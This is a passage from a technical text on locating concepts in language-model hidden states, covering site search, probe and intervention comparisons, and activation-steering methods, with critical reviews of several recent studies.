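Probes, erasers and DAS all start from hidden states at one site, which the researcher must choose. A model with 32 layers and a prompt with five informative token positions give 160 residual-stream sites, and including each layer's separate attention and feed-forward outputs adds 320 more. Searching these sites can show where a concept becomes readable and where changing it affects the output, which are often different sites.

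### Comparing sites fairly

A search has five steps:

1. List the candidate sites in advance. Token positions should have the same role in every sentence, such as the last token of a name, because names vary in length.
2. Fit a projection of the same rank at every site, using the same examples.
3. Score each projection on held-out inputs.
4. Correct for the number of sites.
5. Intervene at the best sites, and at a few poor ones for comparison, using new inputs.

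Comparisons between sites should use the same rank and data, because a difference in either can raise accuracy by itself. Even then, a site with more coordinates gives the probe more weights to fit. An attention head in Llama 3.1 8B outputs 128 numbers, compared with 4,096 in the residual stream. A control task at each site can measure how much the extra weights affect accuracy. Shrinkage should be proportional to the average variance at the site, since the norms of hidden states usually grow with depth.

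Correcting for the number of sites matters even in a modest search. Suppose none of the 160 sites carries the concept, and the researcher tests each probe on 500 sentences from two equally frequent classes. Each accuracy has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the best of 160 independent scores would average about 56%. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% significance level by 160, which raises the threshold for each site from 53.7% to 57.6%. This is stricter than necessary when neighbouring layers have correlated scores. The researcher can instead repeat the whole search many times with shuffled labels, recording the highest accuracy each time. A site is then significant if its accuracy with the original labels exceeds 95% of these maxima.

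Neither correction shows which site is best. If 16 layers all have a true accuracy of 90% and their measurements have independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, the top-scoring layer's measured accuracy will average 91.8%. Its accuracy on new inputs will average 90%.

### Measures of depth

Peak depth is the layer where probe accuracy is highest. Researchers often divide it by the number of layers to compare models. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) trained probes to distinguish true from false answers at every layer of three compressed models. On three natural-language datasets, accuracy peaked at layers 13 to 18 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and at layers 19 to 25 of 28 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

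The exact peak is less informative than the range. On one dataset, Qwen's best linear probe was at block 19, with an AUC of 0.997, and its best MLP was at block 25, with 0.998. Each test set had only about 80 answers, so an AUC near 0.91 has a standard error of roughly 0.03. On a fourth, synthetic dataset, several late blocks reached an AUC of 1.000, and Aiersilan calls the peak's location there arbitrary. Using one fixed block per model would lower the AUC by at most an estimated 0.02.

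The accuracy-weighted mean layer is more stable:

mean layer = Σ_ℓ ℓ(a_ℓ − a₀) / Σ_ℓ (a_ℓ − a₀),

where a_ℓ is the accuracy at layer ℓ and a₀ is the accuracy of guessing. Suppose six layers score 50, 60, 80, 90, 90 and 91%, and guessing gives 50%. The peak is at layer 6 and the mean is 4.45. If noise changes the last two scores to 91 and 90%, the peak moves to layer 5, but the mean only falls to 4.44.

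However, a concept that is equally readable at all 32 layers has a mean layer of 16.5, even though its readability doesn't change in the middle layers. Weighting each layer by its gain in accuracy over the previous layer avoids this problem. In the six-layer example, the gain-weighted mean is 3.1, close to layer 3, where accuracy rises most.

### Why a concept stays readable

A concept can remain decodable long after the layer that computed it, because later layers add to the residual stream without overwriting it. If layer k computes the concept, the hidden state at a later layer ℓ is

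h_ℓ = h_k + o_(k+1) + … + o_ℓ,

where each o is the combined attention and feed-forward output of one layer. The difference between the class means follows the same sum. If the later outputs have the same average in both classes, this difference stays exactly as it was after layer k, and only the scatter changes.

For example, a gap of 3 with a standard deviation of 1 allows 93% accuracy. If ten later layers each add independent noise with variance 0.1 in that direction, the standard deviation rises to 1.41 and accuracy falls only to 86%. To find the layer that wrote the concept, a researcher can train probes on each layer's output o_ℓ instead of the running sum. The results of these probes are still not conclusive, because a layer can read a concept and write something correlated with it.

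To check whether the concept stays in the same directions, a researcher can compare two layers with the overlap measure introduced earlier for probes from different training samples. For orthonormal bases V_A and V_B of rank-r subspaces at layers A and B, it is

(1/r)‖V_AᵀV_B‖²_F,

where ‖·‖_F is the same norm as before. This is the average squared cosine of the angles between the subspaces. Two planes that share one direction, with their other directions 60 degrees apart, have an overlap of (1 + 0.25)/2, or about 0.63. A useful upper reference is the overlap between two halves of the data at the same layer, because estimation error lowers that too.

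The overlap depends on the method for estimating the subspace. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the mean difference was (2, 1), the variances were 9 and 1, and LDA gave the direction (2, 9). If later layers add noise with variance 8 to the second coordinate, the variances become equal and LDA gives (2, 1). The overlap between the two LDA directions is 0.40, although the class means are unchanged. The difference in means gives an overlap of 1, so it is better for testing whether a concept persists.

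In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish layers that form a concept from layers that carry it forward. Among layers with near-peak accuracy, they choose the one where the average score of positive examples rises most steeply, rather than the one with the highest accuracy. In Gemma 2 2B, this was layer 14 for truthfulness, 15 for reasoning, 21 for sentiment and 22 for toxicity. Raw scores also tend to rise as the norms of the hidden states grow, so dividing the scores by the within-class standard deviation at each layer would make comparisons between layers more reliable.

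### Word identity as a false location

A layer can separate two classes just because their examples use different words. Researchers can detect this by comparing each layer with the token embeddings, which contain no context, and by testing on words that did not appear in training.

Measures that need no classifier have the same weakness. Aiersilan calculated a separation ratio, the distance between the class means divided by the spread within classes. It rose through the early blocks and levelled off near where the probes peaked. Both results could still reflect word identity, since a difference in vocabulary also moves the class means apart.

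Attention entropy, which measures how evenly a token spreads its attention, provides a clearer warning. On a dataset that supplied a document with each question, entropy in the first block separated true from hallucinated answers with an AUC of 0.87 to 0.94, better than in the middle or last block. Attention in the first block can depend only on the tokens and their positions, because no earlier block has added context. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the document supports the answer. This pattern may help detect hallucinations, but it does not show that the first block represents truth. On the other three datasets, the best of the three blocks had an AUC of only 0.49 to 0.77.

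A related problem is that the synthetic dataset draws its 200 true statements from only 78 facts, so some facts must occur more than once. A random split can put the same fact in both training and test data, so a probe may score well by detecting repeated facts without representing truth in general.

Word identity can also persist into a much later layer. Palit and colleagues traced where probe scores came from by approximating Gemma's feed-forward parts with a cross-layer transcoder, a network that represents the computations of those parts with a few active features. For toxicity, two first-layer features predicted much of the probe score, one responding to insults about mental capacity and the other to expletives and slurs. The training data paired toxic sentences with cleaned-up versions, so the topic stayed the same but the vocabulary changed. The score rose fastest at layer 22, but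 much of the information the probe used was already available from individual words in the first layer.

### A task subspace in Llama 3 8B

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose that related tasks differ only within a small subspace. They first analyse linear regression tasks with weights w = Uβ, where U has r orthonormal columns. The main error in estimating the task then depends on r instead of the full number of dimensions. They use this result to motivate an experiment and do not present it as a proof about transformers.

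The experiment used 34 relations, such as country to capital, from CounterFact, a collection of facts. Each prompt gave 12 examples and then a new query. A corrupted version shuffled the answers in the examples so that they no longer followed a consistent relation.

To choose a layer, the researchers copied the hidden state at the query token from the clean prompt into the corrupted one. They measured the share of the accuracy gap that this restored:

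recovery = (patched accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy).

Recovery was near zero up to layer 14, became visible between layers 15 and 20, and rose steeply after layer 21. The researchers chose layer 30. However, recovery at the last position of a prompt must approach 100% near the end of any transformer, because the final hidden state there determines the next token. The curve shows by which layer information from the examples has reached the last position, but layer 30 may come well after the model has identified the relation.

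They then estimated the subspace from the cross-covariance

C = HᵀY / n,

where the n rows of H are hidden states and those of Y are vectors representing the right answers. Each answer vector came from the model's unembedding matrix, which turns final hidden states into token scores. SVD ordered the hidden-state directions by singular value σ_i, and the researchers kept the smallest number r for which

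(σ₁² + … + σ_r²) / Σ_i σ_i² ≥ 0.98.

This gave a rank of 68 to 73 in the main runs. With 150 to 210 estimation examples, the rank settled at 61 or 62, so it depends on the sample as well as the threshold.

These are the effects of copying different parts of the hidden state at layer 30:

| Part copied from the clean prompt | Accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% | 0% |
| 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% | 78.8% |
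| Other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |
| Whole hidden state | 65.5% | 98.1% |

The clean prompt gave 66.0% accuracy. In a second test, the researchers swapped the subspace between prompts for two relations. The model switched to the second relation's answer in 58.8% of cases, compared with 3.3% for a subspace from an unrelated task, 2.3% for a random one and 2.5% without intervention. The random control is weak because 73 random dimensions contain, on average, less than 2% of the squared difference between two hidden states.

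These results show that a small subspace has a large effect on the answer. They are weaker evidence that the subspace represents the relation, because the researchers estimated it from answer tokens. The averages of 34 relations span at most 33 dimensions once centred, so a subspace with 68 to 73 dimensions must also contain directions outside that span. Copying the subspace's contents between clean and corrupted versions of the same query cannot distinguish the relation from the answer. The swaps used entities that occur in both relations, which leaves the same ambiguity if the entity stays fixed.

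A swap between different entities could settle this. Suppose the source question is about the capital of France and the base question is about the language of Japan. If the subspace carries the relation, the output should become "Tokyo", but if the subspace carries the source's answer, the output should become "Paris".

In the middle layers, replacing the whole hidden state began to redirect the answer before replacing only the subspace did. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model has the task information before it compresses it into a small subspace. But because the subspace comes from answer tokens, the same pattern would appear if the model first identified the relation and computed the answer later.

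Other tests suggest that the subspace represents the relation. The researchers wrote prompts for five relations in three formats and measured how well the hidden states clustered by relation and by format. They used a silhouette score, where 1 means well-separated groups and 0 means overlapping ones. Inside the subspace, the score was 0.411 for relation and −0.007 for format, compared with 0.022 and 0.173 outside it. Prompts for the same relation often have the same kind of answer, such as a city name, so answer type could explain part of this result.

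The dimensions outside the subspace sometimes matter too. The researchers took the effect of 1 to 12 examples and added it to a prompt without examples. Adding only the part outside the subspace gave 39% accuracy with one example and 58% with twelve. Adding only the part inside it gave 51% and about 66%, and the complete prompt gave 55% and 75%.

The main result carried over to Qwen 2.5 7B, where 45 dimensions recovered 83.7% of the gap. Results were more mixed on a translation task in which the examples determined whether to translate English words into French or Spanish. A 92-dimensional subspace in Llama recovered 40.5% of the gap, compared with 72.0% for the whole hidden state. But swapping the subspace changed the output language in about two thirds of cases, while swapping everything outside it never did.

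### Searching with interventions

Two recent studies searched across layers with DAS instead of probes.

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, studied prompts that call a technician "they", then call a customer "she", and then require a pronoun for the technician. A model could use the pronoun bound to the technician ("they"), the most recent one ("she") or the stereotype for the job ("he"). The researchers ran Boundless DAS for each of these three mechanisms at every second layer and selected the best layer using the evaluation data. In Llama 3.1 8B, this was layer 8 for all three, with accuracies of 74 to 78%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it was layer 14 for binding and recency and layer 7 for stereotypes.

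High scores at different layers do not establish that the three subspaces are separate, so the researchers built datasets where two mechanisms agree and the third differs, and tested each learned subspace on them without retraining. In Qwen, the recency subspace scored 90% on the data designed to isolate recency, while the other two scored below 40%. On the stereotype data, however, the binding subspace scored 94% and the stereotype subspace only 81%. On the binding data, the recency subspace scored 78% and the binding subspace only 34%.

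Trinley and colleagues conclude that recency is distinct while binding and stereotypes overlap. The claim about recency has reasonable support, but the test for binding shows that even recency is not fully isolated. Choosing layers on the evaluation data also raises the reported scores. Claims about exact depth are uncertain because two of the paper's tables list different layers for four of the six models.

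*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) uses one dimension at every site, which makes the comparison easier to interpret. It covers number agreement, pronoun gender and questions with a displaced object, in 15 languages and four models. For number agreement, a model should continue "The man near the cabinet" with "is" and "The men near the cabinet" with "are". At each layer and template position, the researchers trained one direction for 100 steps and tested it on 100 new sentence pairs.

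In early layers, changing the direction at an early word such as "man" affected the output. The strongest effects were at middle positions in middle layers and at the final position in later layers. The grammatical number of "man" may well remain readable at the word's own position after the model has copied it to later tokens, but changing it there then has little effect.

Directions trained in one language also worked in others. The researchers compared this transfer with effects on unrelated words and on the other constructions. Transfer between languages was significantly stronger than either control, using a Holm–Bonferroni correction for multiple tests at the 0.05 level. Selecting the best layer does not by itself explain the difference, because the researchers also selected the best layer for the controls.

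Transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax at all nine positions in the main analysis. Language family predicted transfer less consistently. These results make a shared grammatical direction more likely, although some of the effect could come from similarities between the translated templates. In a further test, the directions also worked with new grammatical labels for number agreement and displaced objects, which is evidence that they don't work only for particular words.

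### What MIB found

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing localisation methods. One track tests methods for finding a concept inside a hidden state. For each method, the researchers tried several token positions, kept the best position at each layer, and reported both the average score across layers and the score at the best layer.

These are some results for Llama 3.1 8B, as the percentage of exchanges that gave the expected output. The best layer is in brackets:

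| Method | Answer letter | Position of right answer | Continent of a city | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 (100) | 77 (91) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| Mask over neurons | 86 (100) | 66 (73) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Mask over PCA components | 65 (99) | 53 (74) | 62 (74) | 37 (56) |
| Mask over sparse autoencoder features | 80 (99) | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Whole hidden state | 77 (100) | 46 (68) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

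The first two columns concern multiple-choice questions. When the source's right answer is in a different position and its choices use different letters, exchanging the answer should make the model give the source's letter. Exchanging only the position should make it give the base's letter at the source's answer position. Exchanging the whole hidden state can transfer the answer perfectly at the best layer, so a 100% score for the answer is not evidence of a small subspace. Position is a better test because a method must change one variable without changing the other.

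DAS was the best method overall, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than individual neurons. All the masks were trained on the same kind of exchanges, so DAS's advantage seems to come from its ability to learn new directions. The average across layers is harder to interpret, because a low value could mean either that a method is poor or that the variable exists at only a few layers.

No method clearly found the carry in two-digit addition. In 17 + 25 = 42, replacing the carry of 1 with a carry of 0 should change the answer to 32. DAS produced the expected output in 65% of cases at Llama's best layer, and Gemma's results were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not compute a carry, or may store it non-linearly. Kumar and colleagues found no shape specific to carries, which fits the first explanation. Classifiers may be able to read a carry from representations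 of the digits even if the model has no separate variable for it.

The benchmark's other track looks for components and the connections between them. Testing every connection by exchanging activations is expensive, so attribution patching estimates each effect from one gradient:

estimated effect = (a_source − a_base) · (gradient of the output with respect to a),

where a is an activation. A version with integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs and was the best method on average. In a small model with a known circuit, two versions ranked the true connections with AUCs of 0.71 and 0.81. Exact patching of individual connections scored only 0.28, possibly because the researchers used fewer examples for it, and because effects of removing connections separately need not predict what happens when they are removed together.

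Attribution scores can narrow a search before a direct test because they identify components that affect an output. They do not show which concept those components represent.

### Features that drive the probe but not the output

Palit and colleagues directly compared the features that support a probe score with those that support the next word. For each prompt, they traced contributions through the transcoder to two targets, the probe score and the score of the most likely next token. They then removed features found only for the probe, only for the output, or for both. The table gives the probe score and the share of prompts where the most likely next token changed, all in Gemma 2 2B:

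| Concept | Original score | Probe-only removed | Output-only removed | Shared removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3, 0% | 101.8, 100% | 36.5, 38% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1, 0% | 28.7, 100% | 0.6, 30% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4, 0% | −20.9, 92% | −11.2, 17% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8, 25% | 41.8, 100% | 2.9, 67% |

The reasoning probe gave all test prompts negative scores, so a change towards zero weakens its signal. For toxicity, removing the probe-only features lowered the probe's score by 60% but didn't change the next token for any prompt. The next token changed for every prompt when the output-only features were removed, though the score hardly moved. A researcher who chose components by their effect on the probe would have missed many that affect the output.

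This is good evidence that some readable information has no effect on the immediate output, but it doesn't show that the two mechanisms are entirely separate, because the researchers defined the sets by excluding features that mattered to both targets. The toxicity probe shared nearly half of its features with the output (166, compared with about 190 of its own). Removing the shared features lowered the toxicity score slightly more than removing the probe-only ones, and changed the next token in 38% of prompts.

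The output-only sets were also 1.8 to 4.2 times as large as the probe-only sets. None of the four test conditions removed an equal number of random features, which would have shown how easily a large deletion changes the next token. The toxicity results in Llama 3.2 1B showed the same separation. The truthfulness probe was only 55.2% accurate in that model, so the deletions' lack of effect on it is weak evidence about how the model represents truth.

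### When decoding and use coincide

When a probe can decode a concept at a site, the model is most likely to use the concept from that site if the output requires it and later layers must get it there. In number agreement, for example, the verb form depends on the subject's number, and by the later layers the model has moved that information to the final position. A probe and an intervention should then both succeed at the final position. At the subject's position, a probe may still succeed at later layers where an intervention no longer works.

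A model can represent a concept without using it in a particular prediction, even at a site that affects the output. For example, if a prompt quotes a toxic message in a report about its removal, a model can recognise the toxicity and still predict the neutral word "removed". The same features could affect the answer if the prompt asked whether the quoted message is toxic. A researcher should therefore repeat the intervention with a question that requires the concept before concluding that the model does not use it.

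A comparison across sites is stronger if it includes both probe accuracy and intervention effects at every site. Choosing sites only by probe accuracy can miss a non-linear representation, while choosing them only by effect size can favour late sites that already contain the answer. If a subspace predicts the concept on new inputs, and intervening on it changes the relevant answers but not unrelated ones, there is good reason to think that the model uses at least some of the information the probe reads at that site. Other sites may still carry the same information.

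## Steering as a test of the subspace

If a subspace carries a concept, moving hidden states within it should change what the model writes about that concept and little else. Steering tests this on open-ended text. Unlike in an interchange intervention, the researcher chooses the new values freely, and there is no single expected answer. Someone therefore has to judge whole sentences, both for the concept and for any damage to the rest of the text.

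### Adding, replacing and filtering

The most common form of steering adds a vector v to the hidden state at each generated token:

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. A researcher can also blend the hidden state with a point s from the proposed concept region:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αs,

or multiply it by a matrix C that passes some directions and weakens others:

h′ = Ch.

Suppose the concept lies along the second of two coordinates and the hidden state is (4, 1). Adding 3 to the second coordinate gives (4, 4). Averaging the original state with (0, 4) gives (2, 2.5), which strengthens the concept but also halves the first coordinate. A filter that halves the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged gives (2, 1). This makes the concept a larger share of the hidden state, but the filter could not introduce the concept if the second coordinate were zero.

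Sometimes no operation can remove one concept without changing others. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) considers two concepts whose unit directions have a dot product of ρ. Removing one with an orthogonal projection shortens the other to √(1 − ρ²) of its length, which is 60% when ρ = 0.8. An oblique map can remove the first and preserve the second exactly, but it must lengthen some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is about 1.67 for the same ρ.

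### Ten methods on concepts with many values

Appapogu and colleagues built MAXBENCH to compare representations of six concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years. GPT-5 wrote sentences that end in a value of the concept, such as "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is Egypt". The researchers recorded the hidden state just before the last word, at one middle or late layer each of Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 4B. They compared ten methods:

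- Two methods find a single direction. One is the difference in means between text with and without the concept, and the other, ReFT-r1, trains a direction for both detection and steering.
- Five find an affine subspace b + Lq, where the columns of L are a basis and the offset b is the concept's average hidden state. The basis comes from PCA, factor analysis (a relative of PCA that models noise in each coordinate separately), a linear probe, a Schatten probe, or the differences between the means of every pair of values.
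- One selects the sparse autoencoder features that best indicate the concept.
- One, a mixture of factor analysers, divides the hidden-state space into regions, each with its own centre and subspace, and picks the region that best matches the concept.
- One fits a smooth curve, or spline, through the means of ordered values such as days.

For methods with an adjustable rank, the researchers tried 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 dimensions. They drew random points from each affine subspace as s = Lz + b, where the entries of z are independent Gaussian numbers. They blended each point into the hidden state while the model answered an unrelated instruction, and reduced the blending weight α as the answer went on. They didn't simply add the points to the hidden state because that made the model return to the same few animals or countries.

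A language model, Qwen 3.6 27B, graded each answer from 0 to 2 for concept, fluency and instruction following. Diversity, also from 0 to 2, measures how evenly the answers cover the concept's values and categories. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four, which punishes one weak score. Scores of 2, 2, 2 and 0.5 have an ordinary average of 1.63 but a harmonic mean of 1.14. These are the results for Gemma 3 1B, each at the method's best rank:

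| Method | Concept | Fluency | Instruction | Diversity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.67 | 2.00 | 1.65 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.34 | 1.42 | 1.45 | 1.14 | 0.68 |
| Difference in means | 0.63 | 1.33 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.04 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.63 | 1.44 | 1.45 | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 1.37 | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.40 |
| Random directions around b | 1.12 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.53 | 1.39 |
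| Five affine methods | 1.50–1.64 | 1.83–1.94 | 1.41–1.44 | 1.49–1.55 | 1.54–1.59 |

Appapogu and colleagues conclude that concepts with many values need more than one direction. The table's comparison of single directions with affine subspaces is weak evidence for this, because only the affine subspaces had an offset. The affine scores also changed little between ranks 1 and 16, so one dimension with a good offset was nearly enough.

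### Why the offset mattered more than the basis

The isotropic baseline, listed in the table as random directions around b, keeps the offset but discards the basis. It scored 1.39, well above the single directions and not far below the affine methods. Removing the offset from the affine methods lowered their scores in all four models.

How the researchers estimated the bases probably explains much of this. They used only sentences that contain the concept, so the basis for animals describes how "lion" differs from "sparrow". Whatever all animals have in common cancels out of these differences and remains in the offset b. Without b, blending shrinks the original hidden state and adds a random mixture of differences between animals, but nothing that represents animals in general.

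The offset also isn't a pure representation of the concept, because the average hidden state before an animal's name contains whatever else those positions share, such as a prediction that a noun comes next. The basis still helped on Gemma 3 1B, where it raised the concept score from 1.12 to at least 1.50, but it did not make the answers more diverse. The isotropic baseline did substantially worse on the other three models, so the result for the smallest model may overstate how well an offset works alone.

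The probes use labels but did not clearly beat PCA. On Gemma 3 1B, the concept score was 1.59 for PCA, 1.50 for the linear probe and 1.55 for the Schatten probe, with standard deviations of about 0.3 across different training samples. All three methods share the same offset, so the choice of basis can make little difference. The sentences also suited PCA. They varied mainly in which animal or country came next, so the directions of greatest variance probably separated these values even without labels. PCA would do worse on sentences like the earlier ones that combined weekdays with clock hours.

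Sampling may also put probes at a disadvantage. A probe can use a direction along which hidden states vary little, if that direction separates the classes. Sampling then moves equally far along every basis vector, including those along which hidden states normally hardly vary.

Prompting, which asks the model to include the concept, did poorly on Gemma 3 1B because the model often left the concept out. On larger models it outperformed the steering methods overall. For days of the week, prompting scored 0.86 on Gemma 3 1B but 1.80 to 1.87 on the other three models, where the affine methods scored 1.70 to 1.84. The spline did better than prompting on Gemma 3 27B (1.93 against 1.87) but worse on Llama and Qwen. A prompt can draw on every mechanism the model has, so its better overall results are a practical drawback for steering but not evidence against the subspace.

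To test whether the subspaces extend to new values, the researchers left some animals and countries out of the training data. On Gemma 3 1B, the affine methods produced 60 to 72 mentions of unseen animals, compared with 41 for the difference in means. Some of these mentions may come from the offset, because pushing a model towards animals in general can also make it mention unseen ones.

MAXBENCH measures unintended effects of steering only through fluency and instruction following, so it would not detect that a subspace for animals also changes the sentiment of the text. Each score is also based on five test instructions and a single layer, and language-model judges do not always agree with people.

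### Conceptors

An ordinary projection keeps a direction completely or discards it. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, use a soft version, called a conceptor:

C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹.

R is the average of hhᵀ over the concept's hidden states, and the aperture a controls how much passes through. Along an eigenvector of R with eigenvalue σ_j, the conceptor multiplies the hidden state by

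γ_j = σ_j / (σ_j + a⁻²).

At a = 10, a direction with an eigenvalue of 1 keeps 99% of its length, and one with an eigenvalue of 0.01 keeps half. Applying C again leaves the second direction with a quarter of its original length, so a conceptor is not strictly a projection.

The researchers estimated conceptors for sentiment, political leaning and depression in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B, using 100 contrasting sentence pairs for each concept. They pooled the data from both poles of a concept, such as positive and negative sentiment. For sentiment in the Gemma models, the top ten directions of the pooled data contained at least 95% of the squared length of the difference in means. Directions from one pole alone contained about 10%, because the difference between the poles cannot appear as variation when only one pole is present.

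A conceptor trained on both poles of sentiment treats them alike, so on its own it can make sentiment more prominent but cannot steer toward positive rather than negative. The geometry therefore doesn't support the inference by Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues that a conceptor can achieve any effect that adding the mean difference can. Because R is computed without the labels, C also keeps any high-energy direction, whether or not it separates the poles. In this respect, C is closer to PCA than to LDA.

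Conceptors matched or outperformed additive steering at layers where the concept occupied several dimensions. Their main advantage was text quality, with 13% of their outputs degenerate, compared with 58% for the additive methods. One likely reason is that every γ_j is below 1, so the filter cannot lengthen a hidden state, while addition can push it far outside its usual range.

The matrix I − C suppresses the concept that C passes. How much this affects other concepts depends on how much their subspaces overlap with the suppressed one. The average squared cosine between the top ten directions of each concept was about 0.19 for sentiment and political leaning and 0.34 for sentiment and depression. These figures may overstate what the concepts share, because R is computed without subtracting the mean. One of each concept's ten directions therefore probably lies close to the average hidden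 state of any text, which alone could contribute up to 0.10.

The average of the γ_j, called the quota, also correlated with probe accuracy across layers, with coefficients of up to 0.96. But hidden-state norms usually grow with depth, which raises the quota at a fixed aperture, so the quota and probe accuracy could rise together even if the quota doesn't reflect the concept. On a dataset about clinical depression, where probes did poorly at every layer, the correlation was 0.07 in Qwen.

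### Contrasting the spread of classes

The difference in means can also pick up features that happen to accompany the concept in the training text, such as a topic. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) try to filter these out by comparing how different classes vary. For each class c, they measure the scatter around the average of all class means:

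S_c = Σ_c + δ_cδ_cᵀ,

where Σ_c is the covariance within the class and δ_c is its mean minus that average. For a target class t, they subtract the average scatter of the other classes:

A_t = S_t − r · average(S_c for c ≠ t).

The k eigenvectors of A_t with the largest eigenvalues form the columns of W, and the steering vector is WWᵀδ_t. A larger r removes more of the variation that other classes share.

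For example, suppose the first coordinate represents topic and the second the concept. The target class has δ_t = (2, 1) and variances of 9 and 1, so S_t has rows (13, 2) and (2, 2). The other classes have an average scatter of diag(14, 1). With r = 1, A_t has rows (−1, 2) and (2, 1), and its leading eigenvector is (1, 1.62). Projecting δ_t onto this eigenvector gives a steering vector of (1, 1.62). The projection halves the topic part and increases the concept part, although the method used no topic labels.

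Differences in spread can thus add directions to the subspace even where the class means agree, which LDA cannot do. But these differences cannot produce a steering vector by themselves, because the projection of δ_t is zero whenever δ_t is zero.

Xenos and colleagues tested the filter by taking about 90% of the training examples from one topic. For ten concepts, the unfiltered vector's score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and its cosine with the topic direction reached 0.849. The filtered vector had a cosine of 0.071 and scored 0.543, close to the 0.583 from removing the known topic direction.

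The new method outperformed six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks. On AxBench, a benchmark of open-ended steering, it scored 0.84 in Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.53 for PCA and 0.48 for the difference in means. Prompting scored higher, at 1.03, but did worse than the new method on truthfulness, personality and emotion. Ratings from 23 people put the five methods they compared in the same order as the language-model judge's scores.

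Much of the gain came from the projection, which raised the AxBench score of the ordinary difference in means by 0.28 to 0.36 points. The researchers chose k and r separately for each concept, but the method still beat the other steering methods in 10 of 12 cases with k = 32 and r = 1 for every concept. These results are good evidence that filtering removes unwanted features, but they do not show that a concept has 32 dimensions, since the final intervention adds only one vector.

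### When separation predicts steering

Several studies find that steering works better when the classes are well separated. A common measure is the discriminability index,

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2),

where m and s² are the mean and variance of each class along the steering direction. In the running example with a mean difference of (2, 1) and variances of 9 and 1, d′ is 5/6.08 = 0.82 along the difference in means and 13/10.82 = 1.20 along the LDA direction.

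*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measured d′ along the difference in means for 36 multiple-choice datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat. Datasets with a higher d′ were easier to steer and had fewer examples that moved the wrong way. About a third of all examples moved the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3 to 50% across datasets. The d′ along the LDA direction did not correlate significantly with the d′ along the difference in means. LDA separated the classes even in datasets that were hard to steer, as expected with only 1,000 training examples in 4,096 dimensions.

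Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the comparison to six models and 38 datasets. They divided the squared distance between the class means by the total variance of both classes:

SNR = ‖Δ‖² / (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. They defined steerability as how fast the model's preference for the desired answer rises with the steering strength. Its correlation with the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) was 0.76 overall, and 0.74 after they controlled for either the dataset or the layer.

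SNR counts variance in every direction, including those that steering does not touch. One reason it can still predict how well steering works is that this variance makes the mean difference harder to estimate. With n independent examples per class, the estimate has an average squared error of (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋)/n, so its cosine with the true difference is roughly 1/√(1 + 1/(n · SNR)). For 100 examples per class, this is 0.95 at an SNR of 0.1 and 0.71 at 0.01. In synthetic data with a known concept direction, Bhattarai and Alhanai found that SNR closely followed how well the estimate recovered that direction.

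Estimation error can't fully explain why steering fails. In the experiments on Llama 2, most steering vectors had nearly stopped changing after 150 pairs, yet many datasets remained hard to steer. More examples would not help if the concept needs different shifts in different contexts.

Separation is also useful for choosing a layer to steer. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tested five behaviours, including sycophancy, in three models. Searching 22 layers at five strengths took 110 runs per behaviour. Searching only the three layers with the highest separation (d′) took 15 runs and recovered a median of 97% of the best improvement on multiple-choice questions. In open-ended text, the median was 90 to 100%, depending on which tokens they used to estimate the steering vector. Predicting whether steering would work on a single input was much harder. A hidden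 state's position along the steering direction helped predict this on multiple-choice datasets with a high d′, but gave inconsistent results in open-ended text.

The relation weakens further when researchers choose the direction itself to maximise separation. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions from regularised LDA to the difference in means. They set the strength of each so that it changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount, so no direction could steer better just because it was applied more strongly. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference in means as the best probing direction in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

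In the running example, the LDA score 2h₁ + 9h₂ differs by 13 between the class means. Moving a hidden state by (0.31, 1.38), along the LDA direction, also changes the score by 13. But the class means differ by (2, 1), so the first coordinate has moved only 15% of the way. A linear probe now assigns the hidden state to the other class, but later layers receive a vector unlike those of either class.

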